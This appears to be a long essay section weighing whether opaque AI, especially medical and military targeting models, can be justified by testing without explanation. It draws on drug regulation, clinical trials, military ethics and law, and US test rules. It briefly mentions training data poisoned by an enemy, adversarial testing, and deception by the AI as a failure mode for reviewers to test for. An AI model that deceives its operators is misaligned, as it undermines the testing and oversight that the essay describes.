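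Other recent reviews are more optimistic. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, from July 2026, lists GSK-3 inhibition among lithium's key mechanisms and suggests that lithium inhibits the enzyme indirectly as well as directly. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, from the same month, attributes the drug's effects to several actions that work together inside cells. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) surveys old and new candidates, including effects on the immune system and biological rhythms, and concludes that the mechanism is not fully understood. These reviews and Belmaker's mostly agree on what lithium does in the laboratory, but differ on how confidently anyone can say which of those effects helps patients.

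Not knowing how lithium works affects how psychiatrists prescribe it. Belmaker notes that no laboratory test predicts who will respond, so psychiatrists have to prescribe it and see whether it helps. They can do that because they will see the patient again and can change the treatment.

### General anaesthetics

Scientists understand anaesthetics better than lithium. After William Morton's success with ether in 1846, surgeons used anaesthetics for half a century without a serious theory of how they worked. The theory that emerged around 1900 was that they act on the fats in cell membranes. Scientists have since replaced it with the theory that they act on specific proteins. Propofol and the anaesthetic gases strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, by holding open a channel that lets chloride into nerve cells. Ketamine and xenon instead block NMDA receptors, which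 carry excitatory signals. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* treats both effects as established enough to build into a simulation of the brain.

As of 2026, researchers partly understand how anaesthetics work, but they have not settled which of the drugs' effects produce unconsciousness. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that most anaesthetics are not selective for a single target. They question the common habit of labelling each drug by one receptor. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* also leaves open which targets matter most for clinical anaesthesia. Lithium is therefore a better example for a defender of opaque models who wants to cite an unexplained treatment.

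Anaesthetists worked out how to measure the dose of a gas without settling any of this. Their standard unit is the *minimum alveolar concentration*, or MAC, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, it is about 2% in a 40-year-old. A concentration only roughly 1.3 times the MAC keeps about 95% of patients still. The MAC falls by around 6% with each decade of age. *Ageing and anaesthetic sensitivity* describes GABA receptors as a plausible part of the reason, but anaesthetists could give older patients less gas without knowing the reason. One weakness of the MAC is that it measures movement, which depends largely on the spinal cord, so a patient who lies still is not necessarily unconscious.

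Anaesthetics also suppress breathing and circulation, and an overdose can kill within minutes. A specialist therefore stays with the patient throughout the operation. She monitors the patient's blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, blood pressure and heart rhythm, and an analyser shows the concentration of anaesthetic gas in each breath. If the blood pressure drops, she can turn the gas down at once. When she turns it off, the patient breathes most of it out and usually wakes within minutes. Propofol goes into a vein, and no routine instrument shows its level in the blood, so she relies on a calculated estimate and the patient's responses.

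Anaesthetic gases are also known to be unsafe for a few people, in whom they trigger malignant hyperthermia, an inherited and sometimes fatal reaction in which the muscles overheat the body. Doctors recognised the danger from family histories in the 1960s, decades before geneticists found the gene most often responsible. Anaesthetists ask about relatives who had trouble under anaesthesia, and give propofol instead of gas to anyone at risk.

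### What US law asks of a drug

Most approved drugs are better understood than lithium. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (2012) cites estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target, the molecule a drug mainly acts on, and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. When the researchers searched the literature, they found targets for most of the drugs thought to lack one, leaving only 13 FDA-approved drugs without a known target. However, knowing what a drug binds to does not show how it helps, so a drug can have a known target and still be poorly understood. In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, Sadri argues that even drugs designed for a particular target owe part of their benefit to other, unplanned effects.

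US law does not require companies to explain how a drug works, and it does not list an unknown mechanism among the grounds for refusing one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA must refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it does what its maker claims when doctors use it as the label directs. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including studies in patients. FDA must also refuse a drug if the company has not tested its safety adequately or cannot manufacture it reliably.

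However, if a drug's mechanism of action is unknown, the company must state this on the label, under heading 12.1 of the standard format in the eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations. For most types of older drug, the eCFR rules also let a company include laboratory and animal findings in the label's pharmacology section only if clinical studies have shown that they matter in practice, or if FDA grants a waiver.

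Even so, a known mechanism can reduce the number of trials a company needs. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally ask for one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). This evidence can include laboratory work on the mechanism. If the mechanism is "nebulous", they write, FDA may still require more trials. The same month, FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism framework" for individualised treatments of rare diseases (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*).

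The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, gives the statistical reason. The chance that a trial's positive result is right depends on the base rate, the share of candidate drugs that work, as it does for a mammogram. The example below assumes 1,000 candidate drugs and a trial that detects 90% of those that work and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that do not. The shares of working drugs are invented.

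| | Half of the drugs work | One in 20 works | One in 20 works, and each must pass two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 450 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 12.5 | 23.75 | 0.6 |
| Share of passing drugs that are useless | 3% | 35% | 1% |

A drug with a well-understood mechanism is more likely to belong to a group like the one in the first column. The same positive trial is much weaker evidence when people have little idea why the drug should work, and the FDA may set a stricter statistical threshold. This is compatible with London's view that tested results can replace an explanation, but the results have to be stronger when the explanation is missing.

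### A plausible mechanism that misled cardiologists

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested this idea.

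The investigators first gave the drugs openly and admitted to the main trial only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which they had. Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the deaths over an average of ten months.

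| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They could not explain the extra deaths but still concluded that doctors should stop prescribing the drugs to such patients.

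This supports London's view that trials should outrank theories, and it also shows that the choice of outcome matters. The drugs did their immediate job of reducing extra heartbeats, so a cardiologist who checked a patient's heart tracing would have been reassured. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, and if a patient died, the cardiologist could reasonably have blamed the heart disease. Only comparing deaths with those among similar untreated patients revealed the harm. A diagnostic model's score on stored scans is like the heart tracing, because it shows only that the model does its immediate job.

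### What makes such prescribing responsible

The case for using lithium and anaesthetics therefore starts with good trials of outcomes that matter. Patients' consent and the reporting of side effects after approval also help to justify their use. In addition, doctors have four safeguards when treating each patient, none of which requires knowing how the drug works at the molecular level.

Prescribers can measure how much of the drug is in a patient's body, using the level in the blood for lithium or in the breath for inhaled anaesthetics. The prescription alone does not show this, because two people who take the same lithium tablets can have quite different levels if one has weaker kidneys. A doctor who finds a lithium level of 1.4 mEq/L can reduce the dose before the patient feels ill.

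Clinicians also monitor the patient, every few months during stable lithium treatment and continuously during an operation. This works because poisoning usually produces signs doctors can recognise, such as tremor, vomiting or falling blood pressure. The arrhythmia drugs produced no such signs before they killed patients, so careful monitoring could not have made them safe.

Doctors avoid giving a drug to people it is especially likely to harm. They identify these people partly by understanding how the body handles the drug, as with lithium and the kidneys, and partly by noticing who was harmed, as with anaesthetics and malignant hyperthermia. The second method works only if doctors can recognise the harm, trace it to the drug and tell their colleagues. Even then, some patients are harmed before doctors know whom to exclude.

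Finally, the doctor can stop the drug. An anaesthetic gas wears off in minutes. Lithium takes longer, but in a patient with healthy kidneys a level of 2.0 mEq/L should fall to about 1.0 within 18 to 36 hours. There is no antidote, though dialysis can remove lithium faster in severe cases. Even after stopping, some patients keep neurological damage from lithium poisoning. Kidney problems from long-term use may also be only partly reversible, which is why doctors test the kidneys even of patients who feel well.

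## How the argument has been applied to weapons

Few writers on weapons compare opaque models to drugs. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, applied the comparison to opaque AI in general and did not discuss weapons. He noted that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, and that pharmacologists still have only hypotheses about how tricyclic antidepressants work. He argued that people can accept such drugs because testing very probably exposes their hidden dangers before the drugs are sold. He concluded that developers should have to test opaque systems more thoroughly than earlier kinds of software.

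Writers who do discuss weapons have reached similar conclusions from other evidence, such as soldiers' experience with dogs, psychological experiments and the record of human error in war.

### Predicting a weapon without explaining it

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that soldiers need to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but don't need to be able to explain how it works. Wood starts from autonomous weapons that have been in service for decades, most of which contain no AI. They include missiles that home in on radar signals and defensive guns that fire at incoming objects based on their speed and heading. Soldiers learn when these weapons work and when they fail without learning to design or repair them.

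Wood thinks the same knowledge can be enough for an opaque model. He assumes that armed forces act in good faith, set the model to avoid false alarms even if it misses more real targets, and do not let it keep learning in the field.

The prediction he has in mind is conditional. He discusses a drone that maps a network of tunnels, an example from a UNIDIR report. Nobody can say exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what it will find, but the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. In symbols,

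P(action) = Σ P(action | situation) × P(situation),

where the sum runs over every situation that might arise. The operator cannot know how likely each situation is. Wood asks only that she know the other factor, such as what an armed drone would do if it met a soldier and what it would do if it met a child. Testers can measure this for the situations they try. They cannot try them all, and Wood accepts that a model may therefore surprise its users.

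Wood doubts that explanations would help those users much. Nobody is there to read an explanation if a weapon operates without supervision, and an explanation might mislead a supervisor. He cites a case in which software highlighted the parts of a photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", then highlighted almost the same parts as evidence that the dog was a flute. The first picture alone would have reassured a viewer. A fuller explanation would take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and hand the system to people with little training on it. He would give explanations mainly to designers and to the engineers who investigate failures.

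Wood's example of a failure without opacity is the 1988 case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The case shows that people can misuse a system that experts understand, but not that explanations are useless to operators. A better interface would have given the crew clearer information, which is much of what supporters of explainable AI want.

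These supporters also see explanation as an aid to prediction. According to an article in Lawfare, explanations would give users and reviewers a more concrete idea of how a system will perform. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats explainability as one way to control risk, because it can help users avoid some mishaps, and adds that nobody can test a neural network in every condition. Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, accepts that explanations may help or harm, and that only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can fully resolve the matter.

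### The comparison with military dogs

Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its handler trains with it until she can tell when it is likely to misbehave. It can still surprise her, but Wood thinks it reasonable to hold her responsible for its mistakes. He expects her to predict this dog's behavior much better than an animal psychologist who can explain what drives dogs in general. Wood's own dog, Buddy, sniffs in six different ways, one of which means that he has found food and should go on the lead at once. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know Buddy's other ways of sniffing well enough to compare them.

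The dog is a closer analogy for a targeting model than lithium is, because the dog also helps determine who gets hurt. Wood uses the comparison to argue that a weapon's future handlers should help train it, try to trick or break it, and follow its repairs and retraining. Handlers could then refuse to use it where they expect it to fail.

Wood also lists limits to the comparison. Armed forces may network many copies of a model, so one fault can spread across a fleet. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas a model may fail because of a programming error, electronic warfare or training data that an enemy has poisoned. A model's mistake may also be a sign of a wider flaw, while a dog's is usually isolated. Soldiers may also become too fond of their machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

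A more serious problem for his argument is that a handler can learn something about a dog's state from its posture and movements before it bites, while an object detector that is about to mislabel a bus may draw the same box, with the same confidence score, as when it is right. Wood's evidence that people can develop a feel for machines comes from pilots and tank commanders, who can sense that something is wrong with their vehicles. But a failing engine may shake or sound different, whereas a classifier can fail without any sign. Testers could find out whether experienced operators can sense a model's errors by asking them which outputs are wrong before revealing the answers. Wood concedes in the later article that familiarity may produce trust without accurate predictions, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

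He also warns against testing only whether a weapon hits its target. A system might reliably find and destroy enemy vehicles without accounting for the civilians beside them. In his view, people could still trust an opaque system if it worked in a great many test conditions and did not attack when the target was unclear or the likely harm to civilians was high. Testers would therefore have to score whether the system refrains from attacking when it should, as well as whether it hits its targets.

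Even so, Wood does not now treat good tests as sufficient, and may never have done so. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. They treat her judgement as a limited resource that runs down as she tires. Suppose an enemy is mobilising, and she can handle the present threats but not a second front as well. If neither a simpler system nor another officer can relieve her, she may hand over a limited task to an opaque system, such as shooting down incoming missiles. They consider that she has delegated too much if she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day.

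This differs from London's position that opacity alone is no reason to reject a tool that has passed its tests. It also depends on a tired commander correctly judging how tired she is. Wood and Rebera recognise that some commanders lack this self-knowledge, and want their superiors to take the decision away from them. They add that even a good model may miss a reason not to attack. For example, it might correctly identify a bathing man as an enemy soldier, but a human might hesitate to shoot him.

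### Human decisions that nobody can explain

Defenders of medical AI accuse their critics of a double standard, and Kovite (2019) makes a military version of this charge in *I, Black Box*. Kovite, a US Army Reserve lawyer who advises the American Red Cross on the law of war, argues that people overestimate their control over lethal decisions because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves.

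She describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they explained their choice with reasons such as liking the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking for reasons. Only a quarter of those given the wrong picture noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made.

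Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He later gave good reasons, including that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. But he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that the feeling influenced his decision more than the reasons did. Her other examples ended badly. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile.

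Kovite concludes that armed forces should demand explanations from machines even though human decisions are this opaque. She hopes that engineers can build models that produce better explanations of their decisions than people do, so that commanders can notice and correct mistakes. This depends on the explanations being accurate, and Wood's husky example shows that they may not be. Lack and colleagues raise the same doubt about the reasons that language models write out. Kovite also suggests that a well-designed algorithm would have avoided some of the errors in her examples, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

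William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people can identify, understand and learn from one another's mistakes. With a model, he says, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong, or to find out soon enough. He accepts that people probably make more mistakes as war speeds up. Kunduz supports both Boothby and Kovite. The man on the ground reasoned badly and did not notice, as Kovite says, but somebody had been able to question him, and his answer later showed people where his reasoning had failed.

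### Certification in place of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, makes the argument closest to London's. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that "meaningful human control", which many campaigners demand, often means little in practice. A pilot who is under attack, short of time and overloaded with information may formally control a weapon and still make a terrible mistake. In 1994, two American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters as Iraqi and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

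Cummings would replace control at the moment of attack with two layers of certification beforehand. Senior people would decide that a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. Engineers and the military would then have to prove, by objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies such targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever meets this standard for moving targets, she thinks armed forces will have a duty to use it. Her reason, similar to London's, is that people would die if armed forces refused the more accurate tool.

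Cummings thought that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met her standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. It uses no machine learning for this and instead compares the scene below with a stored digital map. Accurate guidance does not help if people choose the wrong building. In 1999 an American aircraft accurately bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. In 2019 Cummings judged that learned vision systems failed her standard for moving targets, and she showed one that could recognise a school bus on its wheels but not in unusual positions. That judgement applied to the models of the time, and a newer model could meet her standard.

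Testers who apply this standard face a hard choice between comparing the model with a pilot working alone and comparing it with a pilot whose controllers are doing their job properly. The pilots in 1994 relied on controllers in a radar aircraft, one of whom knew about the helicopters and did not pass the information on. A model might do better than the pilot working alone but worse than the pilot with good controllers. Similarly, a medical trial can make a new drug look better than it is by comparing it with poor care.

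Zając, in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, would also judge autonomous weapons by testing. He puts the burden on opponents of a ban, who must show through extensive tests of specific models in realistic combat situations that the weapons comply with the law. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, and that for a time all of them might. He expects industry and armed forces to press for lower requirements when that happens. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, call for testing throughout a weapon's life, followed by gradual introduction within clearly defined limits. But they also call for "appropriate explainability", so they do not treat testing as a complete substitute for explanation.

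### Whether the law requires a commander to know the reasons

Sullivan, the West Point law professor, thinks the law of war itself gives commanders a reason to want explanations. In his Lieber Institute article, he considers the law's three main rules in turn.

On distinction, Sullivan accepts that a model may recognise ordinary military targets more accurately than people do. He sees a problem with civilians, who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. There is no settled definition of who these civilians are, and under a US naval handbook, combatants must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly do this if she doesn't know which facts the model's output is based on.

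On proportionality, Sullivan accepts that a model might estimate the civilian harm well. But the military advantage changes with the plan and the course of the war, and Germany has stated that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. If the model weighs harm against advantage and nobody can see how, the commander has lost control of a judgement that is legally hers to make. Precautions include verifying the target, which he thinks is difficult without knowing what information made it a target and how the model weighed that information.

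The best answer to Sullivan is that a commander can often verify a target without knowing how the model found it. If a detector marks a missile launcher, an analyst can look at the image or send another drone, much as a radiologist orders a biopsy after a flag on a mammogram. This answer is much weaker if a model nominates a man because of months of phone calls and journeys, since there may be no single picture to check. The commander would at least need to know which calls and journeys the nomination is based on. Engineers might be able to provide that record even if nobody could follow the network's arithmetic, so Sullivan's argument supports a demand for traceable evidence more clearly than a demand for a fully interpretable model.

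His point about proportionality applies to systems that recommend attacks, but hardly at all to a detector that labels vehicles. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to others. They want writers to specify the system, its use and whether it advises, recommends or acts.

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, find no legal rule against opaque AI as such. But an attacker has to judge what harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, and she cannot do so if she has no idea how the weapon will behave. On their account, a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will act in an unforeseeable way. The law does not demand perfect accuracy, and an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. Their example of a weapon that fell short is the M-87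 Orkan rocket. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated it as indiscriminate because the forces that fired it at Zagreb could not direct it at specific targets. People understood well how the rocket worked, and its failing was inaccuracy, which test firings could measure.

Kwik and Van Engers agree with Wood about who should use explanations. They think it is unrealistic for a commander to examine an algorithm while lives are at stake. She needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in her situation, which she can get from developers' and testers' earlier findings. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in places where it performed badly. A Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war partly because its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators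 did not know about them.

Wood thinks explanations are useful to developers, but *Algorithmic fog of war* treats some degree of interpretability during development as a legal necessity. If developers cannot interpret a model, they may fail to discover that it has learned the wrong task, and investigators may later be unable to establish who was at fault. The paper concludes that a state probably cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations.

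This conclusion is narrower than it may seem. The paper describes degrees of opacity and distinguishes models that reveal nothing from models whose variables people can at least roughly rank. Engineers can usually learn something about an object detector, for example by covering parts of an image and seeing whether the score changes. The paper does not say how much they would have to learn. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, likewise warns that opacity makes it harder to predict specific outcomes, and uses civilian rules on "explicability" as a guide for weapons.

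### Right answers for wrong reasons

Boothby raises the central question of whether acceptable answers in tests are enough when a model may have reached them for the wrong reasons and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

Suppose that testers show a model 100 pictures of missile launchers and 100 of lorries. The launchers are all under camouflage nets, because the army that owned them always parked them that way, and none of the lorries are. A model that had learned to recognise only nets would get all 200 right. It might then mark a farmer's lorry parked under a shade net as a launcher. The pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low risk had a similar fault, which also did not show up in its test data.

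A better test, with photographs of lorries under nets and launchers in the open, would have shown that the model relied on the nets. But testers have to suspect this before they know to take those photographs. An explanation that highlighted the nets would have raised the suspicion, even if it was too rough to show exactly how the model worked. Boothby's worry is therefore a good reason for developers to use explanations when deciding what to test, but a much weaker reason for a commander to want one during an attack, provided that the testers have done this work.

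Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for different uses, depending on what the system does and how bad a failure would be. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of force would require a high or very high score. He does not conclude that opaque systems are unlawful.

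Simple statistics also support thinking in degrees. If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result (at 95% confidence) is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or three wrong targets per thousand, even if the tests exactly matched the conditions of use. More error-free tests would lower this limit but never bring it to zero, so no amount of testing could justify a score of ten.

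Boothby's Lieber Institute article places the main burden on the state. Commanders may assume that the weapons issued to them are lawful if they observe the limits set in the weapons review and the instructions for use. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug as the label directs is in a similar position. Boothby's view answers part of Sullivan's objection, because commanders need not investigate the model themselves. But a commander cannot learn from a weapons review whether a particular truck is a military objective, just as a doctor cannot learn from a drug's approval whether a particular patient should take it.

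In return, Boothby would require testers to have a complete list of the things that can make the system go wrong, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI, and to test for each of them. They must also check that the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, particularly for a model that its designers cannot interpret, so in practice reviewers would have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept.

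A group of states has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to an article that Responsible Statecraft published before the convention's November 2026 review conference, twelve years of talks had produced no binding agreement, no definition and no way to check compliance.

### Anthropic's refusal

In a dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to permit their use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on keeping exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He said that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and said that they might prove critical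 to national defence.

The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not dictate which lawful purposes it used a product for. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that declaration in court.

London could accept Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons because it rests on poor reliability and missing safeguards, not on the lack of an explanation. Better test results would remove much of the objection. The Pentagon mostly addressed who had the authority to decide, and did not settle whether the models were reliable enough. The refusal also concerned large general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a small detector trained to recognise a few types of vehicle, which would need its own tests.

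## How clinical trials, medical AI studies and military tests compare

Writers who argue by analogy with lithium, dogs or pilots' mistakes all call for good tests, but tests vary widely. Researchers may have tested one model by having radiologists use it in a trial of 100,000 women, and another by having it label a few hundred stored pictures. Six questions help to tell strong evidence from weak: what the testers measured, on whom or what, against which alternative, how they established the right answers, who checked their work, and who can read the results.

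### Drug trials

Before a good drug trial starts, the investigators choose a main outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a new episode of mania. They compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If measuring the outcome takes judgement, as it does with mood, they try to keep patients and assessors from learning who received the drug.

Random assignment lets doctors prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. If investigators randomly divide 1,500 patients into two groups, the groups will probably have similar numbers of smokers, old people and people with an undiscovered condition. A large difference in deaths is then probably due to the drug. A held-out test offers no such protection against a model that relies on the wrong clue, such as camouflage nets.

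The company that hopes to sell a drug usually pays for its trials. The FDA offsets this weakness by obtaining data on individual patients and repeating the main analyses. Doctors have not always seen as much as the FDA. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, journals left out 22 and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. US law now requires companies to register most trials of approved drugs and post the results, though some do so late or not at all.

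### A strong case and a weak one in medical AI

The best evidence for an opaque medical model comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their breast scans. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial neural network first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

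The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. This outcome provides ground truth for scans that looked normal. Doctors can biopsy a woman whose scan looks suspicious, but they have no reason to biopsy the others, so they learn about most missed cancers only by waiting.

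HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain this difference, which some headlines reported as a 12% cut. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Even if the two methods were equally good, these counts would typically differ by about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13, and they differed by 11. The researchers designed the trial to show that reading with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did show that.

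The other results were clearer. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The latter also reports that screening found 29% more cancers and radiologists had 44% less reading work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that when the researchers analysed the first 80,033 women, the rise in detection could still have been due to chance.

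MASAI meets most of London's conditions, and nobody had to explain the network's scores. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that the software is safe alone. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested version 1.7 of the software, while hospitals can now buy a newer one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but neither version gave it to more than about 45% of the interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but the evidence comes from old cases rather than a second trial.

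A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a much worse record. Epic, a large American maker of hospital record systems, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in 2021. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
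|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Epic had reported that the model scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong's group found 63%, where guessing would get 50%. The two teams defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the gap. Epic disputed the findings and later overhauled the model.

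This model was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a neural network. A mathematician could have read it, but Epic kept the details private. Outsiders found its weakness without seeing the formula, by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients. The case supports London's claim that testing matters more than explanation, but it also shows that hospitals may adopt a model widely before anyone outside the company tests it.

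Most cleared AI devices have much less evidence behind them than MASAI provides. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. They found prospective tests for 148 (28%) and randomised trials for only 22 (4%). For 226 (43%), they found no published clinical validation. The FDA clears many AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no trial in patients. Even in breast screening, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI support to have reported results when AuntMinnie covered it in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

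Most diagnostic AI, like targeting models, has not met the standard that makes prescribing lithium reasonable. A defender of targeting models who appeals to medical practice therefore has to choose between citing drug prescribing and citing diagnostic AI.

### US rules for testing military AI

The Pentagon separates developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system, from operational tests, in which typical users try it in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers software that advises people as well as weapons that act alone.

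A medical statistician would accept much of this testing. Developers may use some data to train the model and some to adjust it, and they share a further set with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It must represent real operations and include familiar examples, unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs. The testers report accuracy, *precision* (the positive predictive value) and *recall* (the sensitivity). They also attack the model, for example by corrupting its data or giving it deceptive inputs.

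The manual also requires testers to evaluate the system together with its operators. They must assess whether users can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. They must also consider how well people can interpret its decisions, so under the Pentagon's rules a good score is not sufficient evidence for a model. After the system enters service, the test organisations support monitoring, including ways to disengage it or return to an earlier version.

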